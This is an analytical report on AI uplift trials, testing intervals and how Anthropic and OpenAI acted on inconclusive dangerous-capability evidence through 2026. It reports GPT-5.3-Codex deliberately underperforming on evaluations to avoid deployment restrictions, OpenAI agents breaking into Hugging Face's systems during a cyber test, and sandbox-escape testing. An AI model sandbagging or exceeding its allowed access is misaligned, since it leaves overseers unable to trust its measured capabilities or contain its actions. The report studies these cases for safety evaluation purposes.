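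Larger, less frequent trials would not help much either. One trial a year with twice as many participants would have about 60% power to detect a doubling, and the average unprotected interval would be about 22 months, almost the same as with two smaller trials a year.

### Matching the interval to the rate of progress

A six-month interval between tests may be adequate when models improve slowly but much too long when they improve quickly. The rate of improvement can also change before anyone revises the schedule. In November 2025, the UK AI Security Institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months (*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, 2026), and newer models then exceeded that trend.

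Suppose a company wants capability to grow no more than fourfold, or two doublings, during the average unprotected interval. Then T/2 + L can be at most twice the doubling time. The table gives the longest acceptable time between tests, assuming the tests never miss a dangerous capability.

| Doubling time | With a lag of 7.8 months | With a lag of 3 months |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | Test every 16 months | Test every 26 months |
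| 4.7 months | Test every 3 months | Test every 13 months |
| 4 months | Test every 12 days | Test every 10 months |

When the doubling time falls from 8 months to 4.7, the company has to test five times as often because the lag uses up most of the available time. Shortening the lag to three months would help far more than any realistic increase in the number of trials. These figures apply directly only to capabilities that grow like the length of cyber tasks, and novices' success in a laboratory may grow more slowly, for the reasons given earlier.

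A company that cannot test often enough can set its alert threshold lower. With six months between tests and a lag of 7.8 months, up to 13.8 months can pass before a result arrives. In that time, capability would grow about 3.3-fold if it doubled every eight months, as estimated in November, and 7.7-fold if it doubled every 4.7 months, as estimated in February. An alert at a third of the dangerous level would have been just about low enough on the November estimate, but the February estimate would have required one at about an eighth. The lower threshold would also have produced many more alerts for models that were still harmless.

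A schedule written in months should therefore include the growth rate it assumes and a commitment to recalculate the interval when that estimate changes. Otherwise the company may keep to its schedule while its evidence about its models becomes increasingly out of date.

### Which error builds up

If none of the models has any effect, ten successive tests at the 5% level have a 40% chance of producing at least one false alarm, just as ten comparisons within one trial would. The implications depend on how the company uses the results.

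If one significant result is enough to bring in safeguards, repeating a test makes false alarms more likely and missed dangers less likely. Two trials a year would produce a false alarm about once a decade, which is acceptable in return for missing fewer dangers. In half of these false alarms, the model would appear to make novices less successful, so no safeguards would be needed. Automated tests produce many more false alarms. A company that runs 20 benchmarks on each of ten models a year, and compares each score with the previous model's, can expect about ten a year. It needs to either correct for the number of comparisons or confirm each alarm with a second test.

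If one reassuring result is enough to release a model, repeated testing makes it more likely that a dangerous model will be released. When a model really doubles the odds of success, a single margin test with a 90% interval will wrongly rule out a doubling one time in twenty, but over ten such tests the chance of at least one wrong reassurance is again 40%. A developer that keeps testing until it gets the result it wants will eventually get it. To prevent this, the developer has to register every trial and base its decision on all of them together.

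#### Why correcting for false alarms can be dangerous

The simplest correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. With ten tests, each result must be significant at the 0.5% level instead of 5%.

This would spare the company one false alarm per decade, but it would make a real danger very hard to detect. In a trial like Active Site's, the power to detect a tripling of the odds would fall from 73% to about 40%, and the power to detect a doubling would fall from 36% to about 11%. With trials every six months, the average unprotected interval would rise from 13 months to about 20 for a tripling, and from 21.5 months to almost five years for a doubling.

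For a hosted model, it is usually better to keep the ordinary significance level, tighten the safeguards after a positive result and run a second trial to confirm it. If the alarm was false, the company can loosen them again. The strict correction makes more sense for margin tests, where an error leads to release.

### Looking at results before a trial ends

A company under pressure may not want to wait for a trial to finish. If researchers check the results halfway through and again at the end, and stop as soon as the difference is significant at the 5% level, the chance of a false alarm is about 8%. With five checks it is about 14%. These chances are lower than for the same number of separate trials because each check includes the data from earlier ones.

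Medical researchers use group-sequential limits to keep the total false-positive rate at 5%. Suppose researchers check the results of a 300-person trial after 150 participants and again at the end. They could require a p-value below 0.029 both times. Or they could require 0.005 at the halfway point and 0.048 at the end, which leaves the final test almost as powerful as it would be without the early look. The second option stops the trial early only if the effect is very large. This suits a trial meant to detect danger, because a company most needs to know quickly about very large effects.

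Both versions fix the times of the looks in advance. Error spending is more flexible. The researchers decide beforehand how much of the 5% they may have used by the time a given share of the data is in. For example, they might allow one percentage point by the halfway mark and the other four by the end. If a new model appears when they have 40% of the data, they can take an extra look and use part of the 5%, as long as they did not choose that moment because of promising results.

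Always-valid methods remove that condition too, so researchers can look at the results whenever they like. These methods can be thought of as a series of fair bets against the hypothesis being tested. For example, researchers could pair each participant who has the model with one who has only the internet, and consider only the pairs in which exactly one succeeds. If the model has no effect, the model user will be the one who succeeds in half of these pairs. If the model doubles the odds of success, that share rises to two-thirds.

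The researchers start with a stake of one and multiply it by 4/3 each time only the model user in a pair succeeds, and by 2/3 each time only the internet user does. If the model has no effect, the stake stays the same on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most one in twenty. After model users win 17 pairs and internet users win four, the stake is about 26, so the researchers can stop and report uplift.

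The same method can rule out a danger if the researchers bet against a doubling. They multiply the stake by 3/4 when only the model user in a pair succeeds and by 3/2 when only the internet user does. If the two groups win equally often, the stake passes 20 after 26 wins each. At Active Site's success rate of 6.6%, only about one pair in eight has exactly one success, so the researchers would need more than 400 pairs of participants to get these 52 wins. Being able to check the results at any time does not make a small trial more informative, and these methods usually need somewhat more data than a trial with one planned analysis.

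### Combining successive trials

Several small trials combined can rule out an uplift that none could rule out alone. If a trial as precise as Active Site's found the same success rate in both groups, its upper limit on the ratio would be about 3.3. Combining four such trials would lower the limit to about 1.8, which rules out a doubling.

Pooling the four trials works only if the models tested give about the same uplift. Suppose that in four successive trials, novices with the model were 1, 1.3, 1.7 and 2.2 times as likely to succeed as novices without it. The combined estimate would be about 1.5, well below a margin of two, even though the latest model is above it at 2.2. Simple pooling is most misleading when models are improving quickly, which is also when the decision matters most.

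Researchers can instead fit a trend through the four results and use it to estimate the uplift of the latest model. This does not assume that the models are equal, but it loses much of the benefit of pooling, because the margin of error for the latest model, on a logarithmic scale, would be only about one-sixth smaller than from its own trial alone. The estimate would also be wrong if uplift had risen suddenly rather than steadily. Researchers could plot uplift against benchmark scores instead of dates, but they would then face the calibration problems discussed earlier.

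Pooling the internet groups is safer because they did not use any of the models. Using four internet groups instead of one would shrink the margin of error for the latest model by about a fifth. But this works only if every test uses the same tasks and similar recruits, and the internet has not become much more helpful between tests.

A run of null results should also make a company less worried, but only slowly. In the earlier example, one null result from a trial like Active Site's lowered the probability of a doubling from 20% to 14%. If uplift stayed the same, it would take six null results to bring the probability below 2%, the starting example's threshold for release without safeguards. At two trials a year, that would take about three years, and the company would have replaced the model long before then.

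### A standing trial that new models can join

Doctors had a similar problem in early 2020, when they had many possible treatments for Covid-19 and no time to set up a separate trial for each. The British RECOVERY trial began that March and randomly assigned hospital patients to one of several treatments or to usual care alone. Researchers dropped treatments that did not work, such as hydroxychloroquine, and added new ones, such as tocilizumab, without closing the trial. This design is called a platform trial. About 100 days after the trial started, the researchers reported that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduced deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third.

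A platform trial of AI uplift would keep the same laboratory, staff, ethics approval and tasks, so researchers could test each new model without repeating months of preparation. Righetti thinks that once researchers have recruited participants, giving them another model is straightforward. But measuring each model separately requires a different group of participants for each one.

Testing two models against one shared internet group takes fewer people than running separate trials. The earlier calculation gave 145 people per group for an endpoint that about half of the internet group reaches. At that size, two separate trials would need 580 people, while a platform with a shared internet group would need 435. Active Site's laboratory could handle about 435 people in three eight-week rounds. If a new model joined at the start of the next round and the analysis took a month, the result would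 arrive a little more than seven months after the model became available.

This would be a clear improvement over an average of 21.5 months, but mostly because of the better endpoint and larger groups. It would still be slow compared with the release of new models. The organisers would have to choose which models to include, and benchmarks are the obvious way to find those most likely to give more uplift than the models already tested.

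The comparison group can also change while a platform trial is running. After dexamethasone became part of usual care, patients who had received usual care in April 2020 were no longer a fair comparison for a drug added to the trial that autumn. In an AI trial, the internet improves, and later participants have more experience with chatbots. Researchers should therefore compare each model mainly with people who used only the internet during the same period, even though they can then reuse less of the old data.

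RECOVERY also had advantages that an AI trial would lack. Thousands of patients were already in hospital, about a quarter of those on usual care died within 28 days, and the researchers didn't need eight weeks of laboratory sessions to find out who had survived. A drug stays the same throughout a trial, whereas a company can update a hosted model without changing its name. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends fixing the model version for this reason. In a platform trial, an updated model would have to join as a new group.

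Tests that need no human participants can already run continuously. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models constantly try to escape from the isolated systems where it trains new ones. A company can repeat such a test every day, so how long it goes unprotected depends almost entirely on how often the test misses a real weakness.

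## What developers did when they could not rule a danger out

Anthropic and OpenAI have had to act on inconclusive evidence several times since 2025. They have usually responded with precautionary classification, which means treating a model as having crossed a threshold because the evidence cannot rule out that it has. The table lists the main cases.

| Date | Model | The developer's finding | Main response |
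|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Could not rule out significant help with weapons | Classifiers and stronger protection of the weights |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | No definitive evidence, but treated as "High" in biology | Monitoring of all traffic, account bans |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | No definitive evidence, but treated as "High" in cyber | Monitoring, identity checks for some users |
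| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | Treated as able to help with known weapons, judged unable to cross the threshold for novel ones | Restricted access, and a public version with broad classifiers |
| August to September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability, then confirmed it | Paused work, delay, limited access |

### Claude Opus 4 and the planning study

Anthropic already had a rule for inconclusive evidence. It explained at the launch that its policy required stronger safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), if a model had reached a threshold or if the company had not yet found the model to be sufficiently far below it. The threshold concerned significant help with weapons for people with basic technical backgrounds.

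The most direct evidence came from a planning study that Anthropic reports in its system card for the Claude 4 models. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and the others also had a Claude model without safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

| Group | Average score | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
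| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 times |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 times |

Anthropic judged that uplift of up to 2.8 times would keep the risk acceptable and that uplift of five times or more would create significant additional risk. Opus 4's uplift of 2.53 times was below the lower level, but Anthropic considered it too close to that level to rule out that the model had reached the capability threshold.

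That was a sound reading of such a small study. If the figures after the plus-minus signs are standard deviations, the 95% interval is roughly 1.7 to 3.7 for Opus 4, which includes an uplift of 2.8, and about 1.1 to 2.5 for Sonnet 4, which does not. But if those figures are 95% confidence limits, Sonnet 4's upper limit is about 3.0, and the study did not rule out an uplift of 2.8 for either model.

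The study could reassure Anthropic or leave it unsure, but it could not show that a model had crossed the upper level. The internet group averaged 25%, so even a perfect score would have been only a fourfold uplift. Anthropic also gave an alternative level, a raw uplift of 0.8. If that means the difference between average scores, it was also impossible to reach, because the largest possible difference was 0.75.

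The other evidence was mixed. Every participant in the planning study made critical errors, and Opus 4 beat experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, below Anthropic's threshold of 27. But external red-teamers found substantially increased risk in some parts of the process. Opus 4 also scored 83% and 72% on two long virology tasks, where a score below 50% would have ruled the danger out and a score above 80% would have counted as evidence for it.

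Sonnet 4 scored 55% and 63.5% on the same tasks, within the range where Anthropic's own rule called for additional evaluation. Anthropic had restricted Opus 4 because of doubts about its danger, but it had less doubt about Sonnet 4 and released it without ASL-3 safeguards, noting that it was below the 80% level. Another reason was that red-teamers had found Sonnet 4 no more dangerous than its predecessor. But the uplift study had used an earlier and probably less capable version of the model, and Anthropic ran no chemical evaluations of its own.

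In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Epoch AI asked whether the evaluations supported the ASL-3 decision at all. It showed that models had quickly saturated most published multiple-choice tests of biological risk. The decision therefore depended heavily on the planning study and the red-teamers' judgement.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes new classifiers that blocked a narrow range of information, at first only about biological weapons. Anthropic paid outsiders to find ways around them and let vetted organisations apply for exemptions. It also limited how fast data could leave its systems, so that a thief would need a long time to copy out a model's large weights. Anthropic might return to its ordinary safeguards if it later concluded that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

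The Active Site trial, in which participants could use Opus 4, later gave Anthropic an argument for removing the safeguards. Its upper limit on uplift was 2.62, just under the 2.8 that Anthropic considered acceptable. The argument would have been fragile, because one more success in the model group would have pushed the limit above 2.8, and the trial covered only part of what an attacker has to do. The trial also came nine months after the launch, by which time the company had released stronger models. Anthropic does not appear to have removed the safeguards.

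### ChatGPT agent and the argument from small steps

In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and carries out tasks for its user. OpenAI relied on benchmarks and specialists' opinions, which gave it less direct evidence than Anthropic had. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), Anthropic was the only one of seven developers that had reported a human uplift trial by then.

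The benchmarks in OpenAI's system card show little change. ChatGPT agent did no better than earlier models on virology questions, and it scored below the median expert on questions about faulty laboratory protocols. It was better at finding obscure information, correctly answering four of ten very hard questions that required searching the literature, while o3 averaged 1.5. But SecureBio had chosen questions that o3 usually got wrong, which favours any other model in the comparison.

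OpenAI also asked seven specialists to spend three to five hours each using a version of the model that did not refuse requests. They thought it could greatly help graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields, but that inexperienced users would still need laboratory skills and judgement. Some of the model's wrong details could set a semi-experienced person back by months.

OpenAI said it did not have "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It treated the model as High anyway because earlier models had already been very close to the High threshold. Each recent improvement looked minor on its own, but several together could move a model past that threshold.

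This reasoning is a good defence against biocreep, but once a company has classified one model as High on these grounds, it can hardly classify a stronger successor lower without strong new evidence. OpenAI used almost the same wording for GPT-5 and continued to treat later models in the series as High. By GPT-5.5 Instant, it was applying the classification to its Instant line as well.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and a test that can only rule out

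OpenAI's "High" level in cyber covers models that remove bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. OpenAI studied past incidents that caused severe harm and found that each had required finding advanced exploits, carrying out an attack from start to finish, and working consistently. It chose one benchmark for each of these skills.

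OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) calls success on all three tests "necessary but not sufficient" for High capability. Failing any of them therefore counts against High capability, but passing all three doesn't establish it. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three, and OpenAI treated it as High. This rule is usable when results are inconclusive because the company can act without first proving the danger.

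The evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex differed from GPT-5.2-Codex was uneven. OpenAI had kept the older model below High because it lacked consistency. On the consistency benchmark, the new model scored 90% and the old one 87%, a difference of about three successes in 102 attempts, which could easily be chance. The improvement in simulated networks was clearer. The new model solved 12 of 15 scenarios and the old one solved eight, though a scenario counted as solved if the model succeeded just once in 16 attempts.

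Tests by Irregular, a security company, showed no general advance:

| Irregular's challenges | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on simulated networks | 86% | 68% | 100% |
| Finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | 72% | 75% | 80% |
| Evading detection | 53% | 52% | 53% |

GPT-5.2 Thinking did at least as well in every category, although OpenAI had not treated it as High. The comparison is inexact because the models did not all run with the same software around them. GPT-5.3-Codex also solved none of Irregular's more realistic multi-stage scenarios. These results are a reason to doubt that OpenAI drew the line between High and not High in exactly the right place.

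A test that can only rule danger out is especially vulnerable to low scores that understate a model's ability. OpenAI counts refusals as successes when it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. It has no equally simple remedy for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes did this on questions about subjects such as biology. In some cases the model's reasoning mentioned avoiding restrictions on its deployment.

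OpenAI varied its safeguards according to how people used GPT-5.3-Codex. Logged-in users had the advanced cyber capabilities by default, but those who often used the riskier ones had to verify their identity. OpenAI also sent some high-risk requests to a less capable model. It published no later evidence on whether GPT-5.3-Codex had High capability, and the question soon lost its importance because stronger models replaced the model.

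### Anthropic's close negatives in 2026

By 2026, Anthropic had one threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) and another for help with novel ones (CB-2). In its June system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic treats the underlying model as having reached CB-1 and judges that it has not crossed CB-2.

The evidence for CB-1 was still incomplete because plans that experts wrote with Anthropic's models still contained critical errors, though these were becoming rarer. In a trial of Mythos Preview, an earlier model, participants averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for those using Claude Opus 4.6, according to a summary by hugobowne (*Section 2*). If failures occurred independently and at random, the chance of a plan having none would have risen from about 0.14% to 1.4%. Real errors are not independent, but the calculation shows that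 flawless plans can become ten times as common while the average plan still has several critical failures.

Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 did not meet CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. jc-aiwiki's notes on the system card mention a tabletop study in which teams of generalist biologists using Mythos 5 outperformed teams of specialists. This result is worrying because CB-2 is largely about whether a model can replace rare expertise.

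Anthropic concluded that the model did not reach the CB-2 threshold, but restricted it as if this were in doubt. It limited Mythos 5 to approved users and gave Fable 5, the public version, much broader biology classifiers than before. SOCRadar, a security company, reports that Anthropic broadened them partly out of concern about well-resourced actors. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reached the same two conclusions about the thresholds, again with some uncertainty about CB-2.

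#### Negatives by comparison

For several other models, Anthropic supported its conclusions by comparing the model with a stronger one. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concludes that the model does not advance beyond the company's most capable model, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 makes a similar comparison with Fable 5. Claude Sonnet 5 scored below Mythos 5 on every automated evaluation of AI research, and Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 5 did not cross the threshold for that capability.

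This saves a lot of testing, and it is a sound way to infer that a weaker model lacks a capability that a stronger one lacks. However, all of these negative findings depend on one assessment of the strongest model. If Anthropic was wrong about Mythos 5 and CB-2, weaker models might also be above the threshold, and the comparison would not reveal it.

Comparing a model's capabilities with another model's is also not enough to show that it is safe to release. Only approved users could use Mythos 5, so a somewhat weaker model that anyone can use may create more risk. Anthropic has to show separately that the weaker model's safeguards are strong enough. It judged that Sonnet 5 would give limited uplift to people without existing ability, but was unsure how much the model might speed up people who already had expertise.

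#### The pace of AI research

Anthropic also found that AI was not causing a sustained doubling of the pace of its research. For Mythos 5, the company's main reasons were that the model was well below the level of Anthropic's human engineers and that the model's capabilities were on the expected trend. Tests by METR were consistent with this conclusion.

Neither reason is conclusive. A model that cannot replace an engineer may still make engineers much faster. A change in pace also takes time to show in the trend. If AI had doubled the pace of progress three months before the test, the new model would be only three months ahead of the old trend, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation between models. And the trend could stay steady despite a large contribution from AI if progress from other sources had slowed.

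The finding is therefore better evidence that no doubling had lasted for a year than that no doubling had begun. To detect a doubling sooner, Anthropic would have to compare how long research projects take with and without AI. METR's trials with software developers showed that this comparison has become hard to make.

OpenAI had an easier decision in February, when it ruled out High capability in AI self-improvement for GPT-5.3-Codex. To reach that level, the model would have to match a good mid-career research engineer. It performed about as well as its predecessors on one internal test and slightly worse on another.

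### Astra and the Critical threshold

On the evening of 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, and announced this the next day. A model reaches that level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out novel attacks on such targets from a general instruction.

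A model with Critical capability is dangerous even before release, because it might attack other systems during training. OpenAI therefore stopped internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. Axios's *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would also slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place.

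In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a separate pause prompted by this break-in. For two weeks, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful behaviour, on its latest models intended for release. In mid-August, its largest planned training run and much of the work on Astra were still paused. Monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing power needed for the activity it covered.

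OpenAI then looked for stronger evidence. Astra had scored 100% on a benchmark of known vulnerabilities, but it might have seen some of them in training. So OpenAI built another test from 20 newer vulnerabilities, and Astra found two previously unknown flaws while working on it. In assessments led by experts, Astra also built working attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. On 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra met the Critical threshold.

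Cyber capability is easier to confirm than biological uplift because a working attack proves that the model can produce one. OpenAI still had to use some judgement to infer from a limited number of tests whether the model met the threshold, which refers to "many" critical systems.

When OpenAI announced the designation, it also judged Astra's safeguards sufficient for release. The model refused 91.5% of requests in tests where users tried to get around its restrictions, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If ten such attempts were independent, the chance that at least one would succeed would still be about 59%, so OpenAI also relies on classifiers, monitoring and action against suspicious accounts. The company limited advanced cyber work to a small group of testers and planned to give more defenders access later. It warned that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate tasks, and Axios' *OpenAI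 to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) notes that these could include work unrelated to cybersecurity.

### Building safeguards before the evidence arrives

A good classifier takes months to build, so METR separates when a company should start developing safeguards from when those safeguards have to work reliably.

Suppose a classifier takes six months to build. With a trial every six months, users already have unprotected access for an average of at least 10.8 months. If the company starts building only when the result arrives, that average rises to at least 16.8 months. If it starts when the trial opens, the classifier is ready before the result.

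Building a safeguard also requires much less certainty than switching it on. Suppose the classifier costs $20 million to build. With the numbers in the starting example, having safeguards six months sooner would prevent $25 billion of harm from a dangerous model. Building early is worth the cost if the probability of danger is above about 0.08%. The threshold for switching the safeguards on was higher, at 2%, mainly because switching them on also imposes costs on users.

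Both companies prepared for their first precautionary classifications. After launching Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic decided that its next most advanced model would have ASL-3 protections, whether or not it turned out to need them. It tested the classifiers on Sonnet 3.7 through a bug bounty, a programme that pays people to find weaknesses. OpenAI had worked on biological safeguards for more than a year before ChatGPT agent. But with Astra, it had to strengthen its research environments after the warning, and it reported "great cost and delays" to its research.

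The right response depends partly on which safeguards are ready. If a tested classifier exists, a company can release the model under a precautionary classification while it gathers evidence. Graded safeguards suit capabilities that many people use legitimately, as with GPT-5.3-Codex. If the classifier works but nobody knows how well it will withstand determined attackers, staged access limits the damage from an undiscovered weakness. If the safeguards do not yet exist, the remaining choice is to delay the release.

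### Caution in place of evidence

Defenders of precautionary classification argue that a mistake does little damage, because the company can remove the safeguards if the model turns out to be harmless, and most people can use it in the meantime. One OpenAI researcher, quoted by Fortune (2025), said it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release ChatGPT agent without comprehensive mitigations. NTI's *Risky Business* recommends OpenAI's approach as a model for other developers.

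So far, the companies have corrected their safeguards more readily than their classifications. Anthropic narrowed Fable 5's biology classifier within months, which reduced the burden on users. But neither company appears to have reversed any of the precautionary classifications in the table, so the claim that these are easy to correct is plausible but untested.

Critics reply that caution can take the place of evidence. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described GPT-5.3-Codex in a post as the company's first model that "hits 'high'" in cybersecurity (Fortune, 2026). In its system card, OpenAI said only that it could not rule this out. Outsiders who read "treated as High" as "measured as High" may wrongly believe that tests have established a danger. Amazon's *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* recommends keeping preliminary warning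 signs separate from confirmed findings. A company could do this by publishing what it measured next to the level at which it chose to act.

If a company will keep its safeguards whatever a trial finds, precaution can also remove its reason to find out more. Active Site has planned a follow-up for late 2026, according to Hindustan Times, but another null result would probably not persuade OpenAI or Anthropic to lower their biological classifications. The trial could still show which kinds of help matter most, which would let the companies narrow their classifiers. An expiry date for each precautionary classification would give companies another reason to investigate, because they would have to renew it with new evidence or explain why they had none.

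#### The top level

A company can easily accept a precautionary classification when it requires a classifier that already exists. At the highest level, the classification may require the company to stop work, which gives it a much stronger reason to conclude that its model is below the threshold. gentic.news argues that the highest thresholds bias findings toward "not crossed".

Anthropic's decisions are consistent with this criticism. In 2025, it treated Opus 4 as having reached the threshold although the measured uplift was within the range it considered acceptable. In 2026, it judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2, although it called this judgement much less clear than before. The two thresholds are different and Anthropic's policy had changed, so this does not prove that the consequences of a positive finding influenced the company. But the 2025 rule required the stronger safeguards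 unless a model was sufficiently far below a threshold, and Mythos 5 might not have been. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi had warned that Anthropic's process "is breaking down", although he agreed with releasing Opus 4.6 under ASL-3.

Astra is a counterexample, since OpenAI announced a Critical classification even though it was expensive. But OpenAI had working attacks as evidence, which would have been hard to dismiss. A company with a borderline result in biology will seldom have such proof.

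OpenAI also decided for itself that Astra's new safeguards were sufficient. A year earlier, the online commentary *ChatGPT Agent* had raised a similar objection, that nobody outside the company could check a claim to have adequate security controls. Classifying a model correctly does not protect anyone if the company is wrong about its safeguards.

As a remedy, gentic.news suggests adding intermediate warning levels. A company could then start building the next set of safeguards when a model reaches the lower level, before having to decide whether it has crossed the higher one. The company still would not know whether Mythos 5 had crossed CB-2, but it would have less work left to do on safeguards if it could not rule that out.

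## Whether commitments hold when they become costly

A warning level is useful only if the company keeps it in place once a model reaches it. Anthropic and OpenAI each wrote the policies behind their own precautionary classifications, and each can rewrite them. Anthropic did so in February 2026, and OpenAI announced in August that it would.

### What makes a criterion binding

A company that fixes a criterion before a trial has less room to adjust its analysis afterwards, but it can still drop the criterion. The criterion binds the company only if someone else can see it, check whether the company followed it, and penalize the company for ignoring it. If the criterion is secret, nobody outside the company will notice when the company drops it. If outsiders can read the criterion but cannot check the results, they have to trust the company's claim that a model stayed below the margin.

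Suppose that ignoring a criterion would save the company an amount K, that outsiders would notice with probability q, and that the company would then lose D. On purely financial grounds, it follows the criterion only if

q × D > K

If ignoring the criterion saves a developer $100 million and outsiders would notice half the time, getting caught has to cost the developer more than $200 million to make ignoring it unprofitable. The loss could come from a fine, lost customers or the departure of staff who joined because of the commitment. Managers may also keep a promise because they believe in it, but a promise that depends on their belief gives outsiders little assurance.

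### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's original 2023 policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety measures fall behind. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped the general pledge.

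In the July 2026 version, Anthropic promises to delay development or deployment in only two situations. Both involve a "highly capable" model, which it defines as one that crosses its threshold for automating AI research. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make the same argument about risk, it will wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

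Neither promise covers a model that is dangerous only in biology, so an inconclusive trial with novices would not trigger a promised delay, no matter how high the upper limit on uplift was. For such a model, Anthropic plans to keep safeguards at least as strong as its current ones. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, which leaves the decision open.

The current policy is also less definite about how to handle uncertainty than the 2025 rule, which required stronger safeguards unless a model was sufficiently far below a threshold. Anthropic now writes that it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail on what evaluations will determine" whether a model has passed a threshold. It also expects that it will often lack the information to tell whether one of the two situations for a delay has arisen, and will have to use its "best judgment".

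#### Anthropic's reasons and the replies

Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite. Its thresholds were more ambiguous than it had expected, governments had become less interested in regulating AI, and a single company could hardly meet the requirements for the most capable models on its own. As an example of the last problem, it cited a RAND report that calls security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would undermine the policy's intent. It also argued that if careful developers pause while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace of development.

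The ambiguity is a good reason to draw clearer thresholds or add a rule for inconclusive results, but not to drop the pledge to pause, because Anthropic already had a workable response to ambiguity and had used it for Claude Opus 4. The case for dropping the pledge therefore depends on the other two reasons, which concern what Anthropic, and perhaps the world, would lose if the company paused while competitors carried on.

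GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI governance research organisation, points out that Anthropic did not lower any existing mitigations. The change affects what the company will do about future models. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi objects that the company is "basically giving up on hard commitments", but prefers an open retreat to a quiet change just before a release.

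Anthropic acknowledges that it had not yet had to choose between pausing and keeping up with less careful competitors. It dropped the pledge because it expected to face that choice. This is more honest than waiting for the conflict, but it also means that the pledge would have constrained the company only while it was easy to keep.

### Badly drawn thresholds and inconvenient ones

Companies often have good reasons to revise a threshold, as the early mistakes in planning the Active Site trial show. A company correcting a badly drawn threshold should be able to name a flaw that would matter whatever its latest model had scored. A revision made because the threshold has begun to constrain the company will tend to come around the time of an inconclusive result, loosen the rule, and change the conclusion about the newest model.

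The changes that Anthropic has recorded since 2024 show signs of both.

| Date | Change | Evidence of a badly drawn rule | Evidence that the rule had begun to bind |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Testing every six months instead of three | Frequent deadlines had led to rushed tests | Anthropic had just missed a deadline by three days |
| 14 May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | The main danger came from large numbers of users, not from a few employees | Anthropic first applied ASL-3 eight days later |
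| 24 February 2026 | No general pledge to pause | Tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold | Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had called its AI research threshold "increasingly difficult" to rule out |
| 26 May 2026 | New definition of the threshold for novel weapons (CB-2) | The old wording was vague | In June, Anthropic judged a new model to be below the threshold, with less confidence than before |
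| 8 July 2026 | AI research threshold not crossed if overall progress is steady, even if AI has greatly sped it up | Earlier definitions had been hard to apply | The change excludes one way in which a model could have crossed |

The change to CB-2 is the most important for biology. Under Version 3.0, a model crossed the threshold if it could "significantly help" attackers, such as moderately resourced teams with expert support, to make weapons far more destructive than Covid-19. Since May, a model has to be able to replace scarce experts, so that a well-resourced team could complete the whole process without recruiting one of a few hundred leading specialists. The weapon now only has to be comparable to Covid-19 or worse. The new threshold therefore includes lesser catastrophes, but a model that helps attackers a great deal no longer crosses it unless it can replace a specialist.

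This difference may have mattered for Claude Mythos 5 in June. Anthropic found that the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards, which is close to the old wording. But Mythos 5 might not have crossed the old threshold, which also required a catastrophe far beyond Covid-19. Anthropic said it changed the definition to better reflect the threat it is worried about, and that reason is plausible too. Outsiders cannot tell from the wording and the dates alone whether the revision changed the result.

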